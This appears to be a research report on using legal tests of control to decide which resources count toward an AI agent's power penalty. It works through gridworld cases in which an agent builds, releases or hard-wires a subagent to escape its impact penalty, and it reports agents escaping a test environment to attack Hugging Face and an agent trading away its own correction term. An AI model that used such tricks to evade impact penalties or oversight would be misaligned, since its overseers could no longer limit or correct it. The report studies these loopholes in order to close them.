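# Using legal tests of control to decide what counts toward an AI agent's power penalty

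## Power penalties and the question of whose resources count

A power penalty is a term in an AI agent's objective that lowers the agent's reward as its power grows. AI safety researchers proposed such penalties so that an agent could do useful work without a reason to gather more money, access or computing hardware than the work needs. Anyone who wants to compute the penalty has to decide whose resources count as the agent's. Lawyers have long faced a similar problem, and company, competition, accounting, tax and sanctions law all contain rules for when one party's holdings count as another's.

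In a hypothetical case, an investment firm runs an AI agent to do market research. The agent has a data budget of $10,000 and little else. Twenty other instances of the same model work elsewhere in the firm, each managing $50,000. Last month the agent wrote and launched a trading program, which now runs without further instructions and has $2 million in its account. One of the firm's clients, who has $5 million to invest, has followed the agent's advice on nearly every decision for a year.

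If the penalty counts only the agent's own budget, it covers $10,000. If it counts everything, it covers just over $8 million, including money held by twenty instances with which the agent may never have exchanged a message. Neither answer looks right. Finding one in between requires an attribution rule, which determines which other entities' resources and influence count as the agent's.

### How a power penalty works

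In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing the agent might do, and training pushes the agent to collect as much reward as possible. Problems arise when the designer leaves something out. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its reward function was slightly wrong, and correcting the function afterwards does not repair the equipment.

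Power makes this worse, because many different goals give an agent reason to want it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of this claim for Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent moving between states by choosing actions. In environments with certain symmetries, including many where the agent can be switched off, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open.

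The best-developed penalty is attainable utility preservation, or AUP. The attainable utility of a goal is the expected reward the agent could collect for that goal if it pursued it as well as it can. The designer picks some auxiliary goals, which need have nothing to do with the job, and charges the agent whenever an action changes how well it could pursue them. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, set the charge by the average size of those changes. For auxiliary goal number $i$, the size of the change is

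$$d_i = \left| Q_i^*(s,a) - Q_i^*(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

and the agent's adjusted reward is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda \cdot \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n}{n}$$

where

- $s$ is the present state of the world and $a$ is the action under consideration;
- $R(s,a)$ is the ordinary reward for the job;
- $n$ is the number of auxiliary goals;
- $Q_i^*(s,a)$ is the attainable utility of goal $i$ if the agent takes action $a$ now and pursues goal $i$ perfectly from then on, with later rewards discounted;
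- $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing;
- $\lambda$ is a number, zero or greater, that sets how heavily the penalty weighs.

For example, suppose there are two auxiliary goals and $\lambda$ is 0.5. If the agent does nothing, it could later collect 10 points on the first goal and 4 on the second. If it rents a large server, it could collect 16 and 6. The changes are 6 and 2, which average 4, so the penalty is 0.5 × 4 = 2. The agent does better not to rent the server unless renting it earns more than 2 points on the actual job.

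The bars in the formula are absolute values, so the agent incurs a penalty for gains in ability as well as losses, even though nobody minds an agent becoming better at the right goal. Turner and colleagues defend this choice in *Conservative Agency* with the case of an agent that expects its operators to shut it down. Hiding from them raises its attainable utility compared with being off, so a penalty on losses alone would let it hide without penalty.

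Comparing an action with doing nothing also has a weakness, which the same paper describes. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, and the agent has two steps in which to disable its off-switch. With the paper's discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch is worth about 250 points. But the penalty is only 1, because an agent that did nothing this step could still disable the switch on the next. In the experiments, the version without a planning model did fail the off-switch test. The paper's proposed remedy is to compare longer simulated futures.

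AUP also penalizes change, not holdings. The penalty for doing nothing is always zero, so an agent that already controls $8 million isn't penalized for keeping it. Legal tests of control mostly classify what people hold on a given date. To combine the two, a designer could calculate the agent's attributed holdings twice, once assuming it acts and once assuming it does nothing, and base the penalty on the difference.

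Two other measures of power recur in this literature. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and colleagues, defines POWER as the average, over a range of goals, of the highest total reward the agent could obtain from its present state. This total excludes the reward for starting in that state and is rescaled so that it stays finite over long horizons. *Empowerment* (2013) defines empowerment as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and its later sensor readings, meaning the largest amount of information that its choice of actions could transmit to those readings.

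Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call attainable utility an indexical measure because it is defined by what a particular agent could do, not by what happens in the world. POWER and empowerment are also indexical. Such measures can still include things outside the agent. In the invented case, they would count the loyal client to the extent that the agent could persuade the client to fund an arbitrary goal. They would largely exclude the trading program, which no longer takes the agent's orders.

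### Where such penalties stand in 2026

The experiments so far are small. *Conservative Agency* used gridworlds, board-like environments with a few dozen states. The 2020 paper used SafeLife, a game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells live and die by simple rules and the agent should finish its task without disturbing the green ones. On a task with randomly spawning cells, Turner and colleagues found that the AUP agent earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects of an agent trained without the penalty. On another task the penalty removed only about a quarter of the side effects, and when they set $\lambda$ high enough the agent stopped moving. Counting disturbed cells measures damage, so even the good results are little evidence of whether the penalty would hold back an agent with real opportunities to gain power. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking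 by Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that his thesis did not offer an approach that reliably prevents power-seeking.

Later work on language models has mostly pursued aims other than penalizing an agent's power. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) estimate empowerment from transcripts of agents playing text games, browsing the web and using tools. They propose the estimate as an evaluation metric and find that it correlates strongly with task performance, so penalizing empowerment might well make agents less competent. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the measure to the user instead, training an assistant to fill in predictable code so that the programmer can spend time on design decisions. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) is a formal proposal that also starts from human power. In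 *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) do apply an AUP-style penalty to language-model agents, but they apply it at deployment instead of in training and use overseers' scores in place of attainable utilities.

Searches of the research literature found no large language model trained with a penalty on its own power. The searches did not cover AI companies' own documents, so unpublished or little-noticed use remains possible. On the public evidence, power penalties in 2026 are formal proposals with results in small test environments.

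### Four channels and five legal tests

An agent can have influence outside itself through at least four channels. A copy is a separately running instance of the same model, with its own inputs and memory. A subagent is a system that the agent creates or starts to carry out work, like the trading program. Persuaded humans are people who act on the agent's advice. The fourth and loosest channel is entities that merely benefit the agent, such as a hosting company whose growth makes computing power cheaper for the agent, even though the agent gives it no instructions. An intermediary is any person, firm or system through which the agent's influence reaches something else.

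In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, describes the attackers as parallel instances of advanced models that OpenAI was testing. It cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found that more than 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 carried out the attack. The shared files included credentials. What any one instance could do therefore depended on what the others had found, and counting only its own holdings would have greatly underestimated the resources available to it.

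The law offers five tests that might help:

- Decisive influence, from competition law. One company controls another if it can determine the other's strategic conduct. This fits subagents best.
- Veto rights, also from competition law. The ability to block a decision can amount to control even without the ability to impose one. The counterpart for an AI agent is any process it can hold up.
- Exposure to variable returns, from accounting. One ingredient of control is that a party gains or loses as another entity does well or badly, which bears on entities that benefit the agent.
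- Presumptions, which appear in many branches of law. For copies, the natural starting fact is a shared policy, the learned rule that turns situations into actions.
- Attribution chains, from tax and sanctions law. A mechanical rule passes holdings from one entity to the next along recorded links, such as share registers. This suits intermediaries.

None of the legal tests on the list obviously covers humans whom the agent has persuaded. The client in the invented case has not sold the agent any shares or signed a contract with it, and can stop listening to it at any time.

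The searches found no published work that applies any of these tests to a power penalty. The tests come from law, but the pairing of each test with a channel and the worked cases are new to this report.

A presumption is a conclusion drawn from a stated fact unless evidence rebuts it. Common-law courts, for example, have traditionally presumed that a person is dead after seven years without word from them. The court needs proof only of the absence, and the presumption falls if the person turns up. Presumptions are useful when the fact that matters is hard to establish and a related fact is easy to establish. It is hard to establish whether twenty instances of a model would act as one, but quick to check whether they run the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. A designer could therefore count the other instances' $1 million towards the agent until someone shows that they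 work separately. This would give the wrong answer whenever they do work separately but nobody can prove it.

### Measuring power and assigning liability

Liability law deals with who pays for harm, while a power penalty needs a figure for how much power one agent has. An agent's liability can change without its power changing much, and vice versa. If the research agent wipes a hospital's records by mistake, the damages may be enormous even though its power has hardly changed. If it wins over a second client who has $50 million by giving honest and accurate advice, its power grows a great deal, but nobody has a legal claim.

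On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a US bill about liability. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* explains that the bill would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Despite the headline, the agents themselves would not be liable. The bill was not law by 9 November 2026, when Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) still discussed what would follow "if it passes". Its prospects are doubtful because Hawley is at odds with much of his party and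 the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

Existing law supports the same conclusion. According to Dickinson Wright, the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law on acting through others, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. A court deciding liability would therefore probably treat the research agent, the twenty other instances and the trading program as the investment firm's tools, and might not need to divide the roughly $3 million among them. But the money does have to be divided to calculate a power penalty, because each agent's reward needs its own number.

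Legal tests of control can still be used for measurement, since lawyers and accountants already apply them where nobody has done anything wrong. For example, a parent company's consolidated accounts routinely include its subsidiaries' assets.

Saying that an agent holds resources could help its company avoid accountability. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that investigators who start from the model's behaviour risk building the company's defence for it. Its chronology of the Hugging Face attack lists human decisions. On 26 May, OpenAI staff saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but did not shut them down. On 5 July, an alert revealed that agents had gained administrator-level access to an internal tool. OpenAI applied partial fixes and resumed the evaluations on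 7 July, days before the break-in. If a designer writes that "the agent" holds $2 million through a trading program, the company's lawyer may use that wording to argue that the company does not hold the money.

This seems right as a warning about investigations, but it isn't a reason to avoid measuring an agent's power. Rating how much a crane can lift doesn't make the crane responsible for an accident. Similarly, attainable utility measures what a system could bring about and requires no claim about its intentions. Counting the $2 million towards the agent also doesn't subtract it from the firm, just as a subsidiary's assets still belong to the subsidiary when they appear in its parent's accounts. Someone at the company chooses $\lambda$, the auxiliary goals and the attribution rule. If those settings were lax, or if the agent's measured power rose for weeks before an attack and nobody acted,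 the records could help show that the developer "had reason to know".

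## Why a penalty on the agent alone misses its subagents

A penalty on what the agent itself could do largely misses the trading program's $2 million, so the agent has an incentive to build more programs like it to gain reward without the penalty. Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) works through this problem in a gridworld small enough to check by hand.

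### The blue button and the red button

The agent is a robot that moves one square per turn. It can handle objects in the eight squares around it, and three pieces to its west fit together into a second robot, the subagent. A blue button lies far to the east, and the agent earns a reward of 1 the first time a robot moves onto it. A reward that comes $k$ turns from now is worth $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, so earlier rewards are worth more. A one-way door just before the button lets robots through but not back.

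The penalty is based on an auxiliary goal that gives 1 point the first time any robot steps on a red button. The agent starts eight moves from the button, so its attainable utility for this goal starts at $\gamma^8$. Pressing the button doesn't help the agent do its job. The button represents whatever the designer doesn't want the agent to be able to do. Armstrong suggests imagining that a robot that lingers near it has a small chance of escaping into the real world.

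Armstrong first takes a penalty on gains in power only:

$$D = \max\left(0,\; V_A(s_t) - V_A(s'_t)\right)$$

where

- $s_t$ is the present state of the world;
- $s'_t$ is the baseline, here the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start;
- $V_A(s)$ is the agent's attainable utility for the red goal in state $s$.

The agent maximizes its blue reward minus $\lambda D$. Nothing in this world changes unless the agent acts, so the baseline value stays at $\gamma^8$. Without a subagent, the penalty is zero as long as the agent stays at least eight moves from the red button, and it grows as the agent gets closer.

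The agent can reach the blue button by a short corridor that passes right beside the red button, or by a winding one that stays farther from it but takes 28 turns. Armstrong doesn't specify $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the winding route is worth 0.95²⁸, or about 0.24. On the short route, the agent is at one point a single move from the red button. Its attainable utility there is 0.95 against a baseline of 0.66, so the penalty for that turn alone is $0.29\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is large, the agent takes the winding route, as the designer intended.

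The subagent can go down the short corridor and press the blue button in nine turns. If the agent needs five turns to build the subagent, the reward arrives after 14 turns and is worth about 0.49, double what the agent could get by walking. The agent does better by building than by walking whenever building takes fewer than 19 turns.

The subagent's walk adds no penalty because $V_A$ depends on where the agent is. When the subagent stands directly above the red button, it can press the button in one move, so its own attainable utility is 0.95. The agent is still at its starting point, eight moves away, so its attainable utility is 0.66. That equals the baseline, so the penalty is zero.

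The agent must also avoid a penalty while building the subagent. In Armstrong's recipe, the agent assembles the subagent without legs, fixes its program so that nobody can easily change it, and only then attaches the legs. The subagent is programmed to stand still until it sees that the agent is not heading for the red button. If the agent did head there, the subagent would neither help nor hinder, so $V_A$ stays constant throughout. If the agent attached the legs while the program could still be changed, it might be able to send the subagent to the red button, which would raise $V_A$.

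Armstrong then removes the one-way door. This puts the last stretch of the winding corridor within eight moves of the red button too, so the agent incurs some penalty on every route to the blue button. With a subagent, it can stay where it started and incur no penalty.

### Gaining power and losing it

The penalty still restrains the subagent a little, but it limits only what the subagent does, not what it could do, as it does for the agent. Suppose the red button fills the corridor, so that any robot going through has to step on it. Then the agent could get the red reward just by waiting, $V_A$ would climb towards 1 as the subagent approached, and the penalty would apply. So the subagent must not press the red button, although it may stand next to it. Armstrong also considers a red goal that gives a reward only if a robot stays on the button for an odd number of turns. The subagent may then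 walk across as long as it pauses for one extra turn. The agent may not cross even if it pauses, because while on the button it could always choose to leave after an odd number of turns.

Penalties on losing power behave differently. In a second layout, the agent starts 15 moves from the red button and incurs a penalty if $V_A$ falls below $\gamma^{15}$, which is 0.46 at $\gamma = 0.95$. Suppose the agent gives its legs to a subagent that has none. The agent can no longer reach the red button, so its attainable utility drops to zero unless the subagent goes there. If the subagent goes there and presses the button, the button is used up, the attainable utility is zero from then on, and the penalties start anyway, so an independent subagent doesn't help the agent avoid them. An obedient subagent does help, because the agent could still order it onto the button, but then the two together really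 have kept the ability that the designer wanted to preserve.

The general result follows from comparing the agent with the pair. Write $v(\pi_A, \pi_S)$ for the expected red reward when the agent follows policy $\pi_A$ and the subagent follows $\pi_S$, and write $\sigma$ for the program that fixes how the subagent responds to the agent. Then

$$V_A = \max_{\pi_A} v(\pi_A, \sigma(\pi_A)) \qquad V_{\text{pair}} = \max_{\pi_A,\, \pi_S} v(\pi_A, \pi_S)$$

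The second maximum covers every option in the first and more, so $V_{\text{pair}}$ is at least as large as $V_A$. A penalty that keeps $V_A$ from falling below the baseline therefore does the same for $V_{\text{pair}}$, but one that keeps $V_A$ from rising above the baseline doesn't limit $V_{\text{pair}}$. With the subagent beside the red button, $V_A$ is 0.66 and $V_{\text{pair}}$ is 0.95. So a subagent lets an agent get around a limit on gaining power, though not one on losing power, and the limit on gaining power matters more to anyone worried about powerful AI.

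Attainable utility preservation penalizes an agent for both increases and decreases in its attainable utility. To avoid the penalty, the agent needs some control over its subagent, but not enough to raise its own attainable utility. Armstrong compares this to carrying little cash but keeping a bank card. In *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (Armstrong, 2020), the subagent commits to going to the red button if the agent ever asks, and then takes the agent apart. The agent never asks, but because it could have, its attainable utility stays the same.

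### Two baselines

These results all use the inaction baseline, which compares the present with a world where the agent never acted. The formula in *Conservative Agency* uses a stepwise baseline, which compares acting now with doing nothing now. So doing nothing gets zero penalty, a weakness that becomes much more serious once the agent can build a subagent.

The agent builds a subagent programmed to stand still for two turns and then pursue the agent's goal. At launch, the agent could reach the red button at least as quickly as the subagent could, so launching it does not change $V_A$. The agent then does nothing forever, so the penalty compares a state of the world with itself and is zero whatever the subagent does, including pressing the red button.

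Researchers at DeepMind had dealt with similar problems by comparing longer simulated futures. Whether this helps against subagents depends on what the agent does in the simulation. If the simulated agent behaves differently from the real one, the subagent can be programmed to detect the difference, preserving the agent's abilities in the simulated case and ignoring them in the real one. If the simulated agent also does nothing, the subagent can't tell the two apart, and the comparison becomes an inaction baseline that starts when the subagent is created. That is an improvement, but it still leaves the problem from the first gridworld, where the subagent could take the short corridor.

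Armstrong's results, sorted by what the penalty discourages, are these:

| The penalty discourages | Does a subagent defeat it under the stepwise baseline? | Under the inaction baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the world, whoever causes them | Yes | No |
| Losses of the agent's own ability | Yes | No |
| Gains in the agent's own ability | Yes | Mostly |

The inaction baseline looks better in every row, but it can give an agent a reason to undo the effects of something useful it has done, because this brings the world closer to the one where it never acted. The stepwise version was partly meant to avoid this.

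### Obedient and released subagents

Suppose the agent could shout "go south!" when the subagent was above the red button, and the subagent would obey. The agent's best way to get the red reward would then be to shout, which takes one turn, so $V_A$ would be 0.95 and the short corridor would incur the penalty after all. Armstrong concludes that an agent has to give up some control over a subagent before the subagent can help it get around a limit on gaining power.

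An obedient subagent needs no attribution rule, because the agent's attainable utility already includes what the subagent can do for it. If the trading program accepted payment instructions from the agent, the agent could spend the $2 million on any auxiliary goal, and the penalty would cover the money. Attainable utility doesn't include a released subagent, whose program was fixed at creation and which no longer takes orders. The agent can therefore lower its measured power by giving up control of the program, which goes on trading with the same money and the strategy the agent chose for it. This is a bad incentive, because a program that nobody can redirect is harder to correct than one that takes orders. Competition law's test of decisive influence is the natural candidate for a rule that counts released subagents toward the agent's penalty.

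A designer might instead penalize anybody's ability to reach the red button. A reader commenting on Armstrong's post considered a change of this kind, dropping the comparison with doing nothing, and pointed out that it would give the agent a reason to stop humans from becoming too good at the auxiliary goal. The reader objected that the penalty "does not distinguish between humans and sub-agents". They also asked who is responsible when a couple's son breaks a vase, and suggested that a robust measure may have to be as complicated as the rules people use for such cases. Turner replied that responsibility is "a red herring" in measuring impact. He is right that the designer doesn't need to know who deserves blame, but the designer does have to decide which robots' abilities go into the sum, and the vase is a fair example of how hard that is.

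### The boulder

Armstrong doubts that adding the subagent's attainable utility to the penalty can fix this, because someone would first have to specify what a subagent is and what it could do. The robot in the short corridor might be brainless and only go straight. It might even be a boulder that the agent set rolling. Nobody can sensibly ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south. Momentum keeps the boulder from turning much as a program keeps a hard-wired robot from turning, so it is hard to see why only one of them should have an attainable utility.

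Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, builds the same idea into a formal model. His equations treat the agent, its subagents, people and falling apples as physical processes, all represented by a single function that gives the probability of each next state. Holtman doesn't assume that an agent would distinguish a machine it steers by digital commands from a human it steers by messages. This shortens his proofs, but the model also doesn't separate the agent's subagents from everything else, so a penalty can't single them out.

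A causal definition of agency might distinguish subagents from ordinary objects. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) treats a system as an agent if it would have behaved differently had its actions had different effects. If the blue button in the gridworld is moved to the south and the run is restarted, the boulder still rolls east, and a robot with the fixed instruction "go nine squares east" still goes east. A robot that plans its own route turns south. The definition therefore counts the planning robot as an agent, but not the boulder or the hard-wired robot.

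That seems a sensible place to draw the line. A device with one fixed course adds little to anyone's options, and it matters because of where it is going. The trading program is more like the planner because it reacts to prices, which is probably also why it controls more money. So the boulder objection is weakest for the subagents that matter most. But the definition settles only whether something is an agent, not whose agent it is or which other goals the designer should imagine it pursuing when working out what it "could" do. If the test includes the period before launch, the hard-wired robot's classification changes again, because its maker would have programmed it to go south. The classification of a boulder that the agent aimed would change too.

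The agent can also avoid the penalty by restricting itself, which no definition of a subagent can prevent. This works because the penalty depends on the agent's future options. In Armstrong's example, an agent makes itself unable to turn while walking. It can then go down the short corridor itself without incurring the penalty, because it can't step aside to the red button.

### Turner's reply: penalize ability at the job itself

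The gridworld trick works because the auxiliary goal differs from the job, so the subagent can do the job while the agent's ability to reach the red button stays constant. Three days after Armstrong's post, Turner proposed using the job itself as the auxiliary goal. An agent seeks power to do its job better, he reasoned, so the designer should penalize gains in its ability to do that job. A subagent could keep that ability constant only by holding back on the job, and then the agent would have no reason to build it.

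After several refinements his penalty was

$$\lambda \cdot \frac{\max\left(V_a - V_\varnothing,\; 0\right)}{V^*(s) - Q^*(s,\varnothing)}$$

where

- $V_a$ is the agent's expected attainable utility for the job after it takes action $a$;
- $V_\varnothing$ is the same quantity after one turn of doing nothing;
- $V^*(s)$ is its attainable utility for the job now, and $Q^*(s,\varnothing)$ is what remains of that if it wastes this turn.

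The numerator leaves out any reward collected that turn, so the agent is penalized for becoming more able to earn reward later, but not for earning it now. The denominator is what the agent would lose by wasting a turn, and dividing by it keeps the penalty from shrinking when each step changes little. Turner tested the formula on the off-switch gridworld. Under the older version, the agent disabled its off-switch whenever $\lambda$ was 1 or less, while under the new one it did so only when $\lambda$ was 0.125 or less.

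Armstrong found a way around this as well, and Turner published it in an appendix. Suppose the subagent takes $N$ turns to build. The agent programs it so that, if finished on time, it holds both robots still for one turn and then does the job as well as it can. If finished a turn late, it starts the job at once. The job therefore gets done equally soon whether the agent keeps building or pauses for a turn. The penalty compares those two options, so it is zero at every stage of construction. Once the subagent is running, the agent does nothing and the penalty stays at zero.

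In the gridworld, Turner's formula even favours the subagent. The agent receives a penalty of roughly $\lambda$ for each step it takes towards the blue button except the last, but no penalty for the subagent's steps. The proposal is also hard to tune, because the agent simply maximizes its reward when $\lambda$ is low and does very little when it is high.

Using the job as the auxiliary goal therefore closes the loophole that depends on having two different goals, but not the one that depends on doing nothing. Turner expected that the second could be fixed by changing the design, though he allowed that it had survived all his other changes, which was some evidence that it is harder to fix. He later added a warning that the whole discussion treats a reward function as the agent's goal, which he had come to think misrepresents how training works.

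### Binding the subagent instead

Another approach leaves the agent's penalty unchanged and restricts which subagents it may build. It comes from work on corrigibility, which means not resisting correction or shutdown by the people in charge. One of the conditions Nate Soares and colleagues set for a corrigible agent in 2015 is that it should build subagents only if they also obey shutdown commands. Holtman says the designs considered in 2015 failed this condition and claims that his own design meets it.

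Holtman's running example is an agent in charge of a car factory. The agent earns more from petrol cars than from electric ones until the public presses a button that ends petrol production, and it can divert effort into lobbying to delay this. Holtman adds a correction term that compensates the agent, when the button is pressed, for whatever it loses as a result. In his simulations, the agent then stops lobbying. He adds a second term for cases where the first is not enough, and proves that an agent with both terms is corrigible in a large class of worlds without hostile forces.

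One of his simulations shows how much that last condition matters. A visitor offers the agent free petrol cars if it replaces itself with a successor that lacks the correction term. The agent refuses four cars and accepts six, and the successor goes back to lobbying. When Holtman deducts 10,000 points for any change to the reward function, the agent refuses until the offer reaches about 5,000 cars. He warns against setting the deduction too high, since the agent would then spend its resources guarding against giant meteorites.

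*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) calls the condition on subagents "corrigible progeny". Every subagent must obey shutdown, leave the off-switch alone, and build only subagents that do the same. Nayebi's agent maximizes a weighted sum of five separate quantities. From the highest weight to the lowest, they reward waiting for human approval, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having little impact (a form of attainable utility preservation), and doing the task. The weights differ enough that no gain on the task can make up for a breach of any of the other four.

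Nayebi's Theorem 3 covers an agent that acts over $T$ rounds and can launch subagents. A failure is any round in which the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or takes an irreversible step. The theorem puts a ceiling on the chance of any failure:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le e \cdot C \cdot \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma} + \dots + \frac{1}{\gamma^{T-1}}\right)$$

where $e$ combines the error in the five learned quantities with the agent's shortfall from perfect planning, $C$ depends on the gaps between the weights, and $\gamma$ is again the discount factor.

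This guarantee can apply only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9, which means that a reward one round away counts for less than a ninth of a reward now. This is because the proof requires each safety margin to exceed $2B\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B$ is at least the sum of the four safety weights. The smallest margin is at most the fourth weight, and the sum is more than four times that weight. With $\gamma$ this small, the bracket in the formula grows very quickly with the number of rounds. At $\gamma = 0.05$, it is 421 for three rounds and about 539 billion for ten, so the ceiling on the probability soon exceeds 1 unless the errors are almost zero. The theorem therefore guarantees practically nothing for an agent that plans over days, although a better proof might guarantee something useful.

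Nayebi covers subagents by defining a special "spawn" action so that whatever it launches inherits the five quantities. In practice, he would have developers hard-wire this. But his list of ordinary actions also includes writing files, so an agent could make a subagent without spawning anything by writing a trading script and getting it to run. To prevent this, a developer would have to recognise subagents however they are created, which is the difficulty described in the boulder objection. The approval rule gives some protection because a human would have to agree to each step, but only if the human understands what the script does.

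Checking subagents afterwards also has limits. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the conditions. The proof uses an agent that breaks them only if some arbitrary program finishes running, so a perfect checker would solve the halting problem, which is known to be impossible. But checking is possible and reasonably fast over a fixed number of steps. For example, an overseer could clear the trading program for its next thousand steps and then check it again.

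Even perfect inheritance would not solve the measurement problem. A trading program that obeys every shutdown command still has $2 million until someone gives the command. It would have its own low-impact term, but that term covers only its own abilities, so twenty such programs could each stay within their limits while no penalty counted their combined holdings.

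## Decisive influence, tested on subagents

When one company buys another, competition authorities ask whether the buyer could determine how the other behaves, but when a subsidiary has joined a cartel, they ask whether the parent actually determined its behaviour. The two questions can have different answers for the trading program that the research agent launched, so the designer's choice between them affects whether the program's $2 million counts.

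### Capacity and exercise in competition law

The EU Merger Regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2004) requires companies to notify the European Commission of large mergers and takeovers before carrying them out. It applies when control of a business changes hands. Article 3(2) defines control as rights, contracts or "any other means" that give someone "the possibility of exercising decisive influence" over the business. Owning its assets can be enough, as can having rights over the membership, votes or decisions of its board. Someone who doesn't hold these rights but has the power to exercise them also has control. That would matter for an AI agent, which may have no bank account of its own but have the password to someone else's.

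In a notice on the regulation's predecessor, reproduced by the legal research service Lexploria, the Commission stressed that control can exist even if nobody exercises the influence. Companies can acquire control even if that isn't their declared intention. The Commission published new draft guidelines for assessing mergers in April 2026, but the 2004 regulation remains in force, according to Mondaq's *Draft Revised Merger Guidelines*.

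Actual influence matters when the Commission fines a parent company for what its subsidiary did, as in the Court of Justice of the European Communities' *Akzo Nobel & Ors v Commission* (2009). The Commission had fined five companies in the Akzo Nobel group €20.99 million for joining a cartel in choline chloride, a vitamin used mainly in animal feed. The parent had not taken part, but it owned all the shares in the other four, directly or through other subsidiaries.

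The Court held that a parent is responsible for the conduct of a subsidiary that "does not decide independently upon its own conduct on the market" and carries out the parent's instructions in all material respects. A parent that fully owns a subsidiary can exercise decisive influence over it, and the Court presumed that the parent does so unless it proves that the subsidiary acts independently. The Court rejected Akzo Nobel's argument that the Commission needed further evidence of actual influence.

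The presumption links the capacity to control a wholly owned subsidiary with the exercise of that control, but the two are separate facts. The International Accounting Standards Board's *Basis for Conclusions on IFRS 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2011) gives an example in which one shareholder has 70% of the votes and never uses them, while another has 30% and always votes. Although the active shareholder may have made every decision so far, the Board attributes power to the passive one, who could outvote the other at any time.

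Timing probably explains why the two branches of competition law differ. A merger authority usually decides before the companies combine, when the buyer hasn't yet influenced anything, while an authority imposing a fine looks back at years of conduct. A power penalty is closer to merger control because it has to affect the agent's choice before the agent acts.

### The two tests applied to a subagent

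Neither the regulation nor the judgment deals with AI, so the formulas and figures below are a new translation. The capacity test becomes a question about the agent's present actions: could it make the subagent pursue any of a range of goals? For goal number $i$, the agent's capacity is

$$k_i = \frac{\max_a u_i(a) - u_i(\varnothing)}{u_i^{\max} - u_i(\varnothing)}$$

where

- $a$ is any action the agent could take now, including sending the subagent a message;
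- $u_i(a)$ is how well the subagent would then serve goal $i$;
- $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing;
- $u_i^{\max}$ is the best the subagent could do for goal $i$ if it worked on nothing else.

The agent's overall capacity, $K$, is the average of these fractions over the designer's list of goals, excluding any goal the subagent already serves as well as it can. $K$ is 1 if the agent can make the subagent serve any goal on the list as well as it can, and 0 if nothing the agent does now would make a difference.

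The exercise test looks at what the subagent did over some period:

$$E = \frac{\text{decisions that would have differed if the agent had done nothing}}{\text{all the subagent's decisions}}$$

Estimating $E$ means rerunning the period in simulation without the agent's actions, which is practical for a small program but much harder for one that deals with people.

Suppose the list has three goals (renting servers, paying for advertising and giving to a charity) and the designer measures each by the dollars spent on it. Left alone, the trading program spends nothing on any of them.

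If the program follows the agent's orders, the agent can direct all $2 million toward any goal, so $K$ is 1. If the agent's orders also changed 180 of the program's last 200 trades, $E$ is 0.9.

Now suppose the agent never gives orders but can recall the program and take over its account. Selling the shares in a hurry would lose $100,000, leaving $1.9 million that the agent could direct to any of the goals, so $K$ is 0.95. The agent has never recalled the program, which has traded exactly as it would have without the agent, so $E$ is 0.

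If the agent has released the program, it can neither give orders nor recall it. Both $K$ and $E$ are 0.

However, the result for $E$ depends on when the period starts. If it starts before the launch, doing nothing means never writing the program, so all of the program's trades would have differed.

| Trading program | Capacity ($K$) | Exercise ($E$) since launch | Exercise ($E$) from before launch |
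|---|---|---|---|
| Takes orders | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Can be recalled, never is | 0.95 | 0 | 1 |
| Released | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The released program fails the capacity test, as expected from Armstrong's gridworld, because $K$, like attainable utility, measures only what the agent could do from now on. The capacity test therefore adds very little for a designer who already uses attainable utility. It is more useful if the penalty adds up recorded holdings such as account balances, because the test would then make the first two programs count toward the penalty.

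The exercise test covers the released program only if the period it examines includes the launch. The Court's wording in *Akzo Nobel* could support including it, since a released program carries out its maker's instructions, all of them received at launch. But a subsidiary has managers who can start or stop following instructions, and the Court had no reason to consider a subsidiary that couldn't. If the period starts at launch, the test also gives the same result for everything the agent has made.

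### Delays and hidden controls

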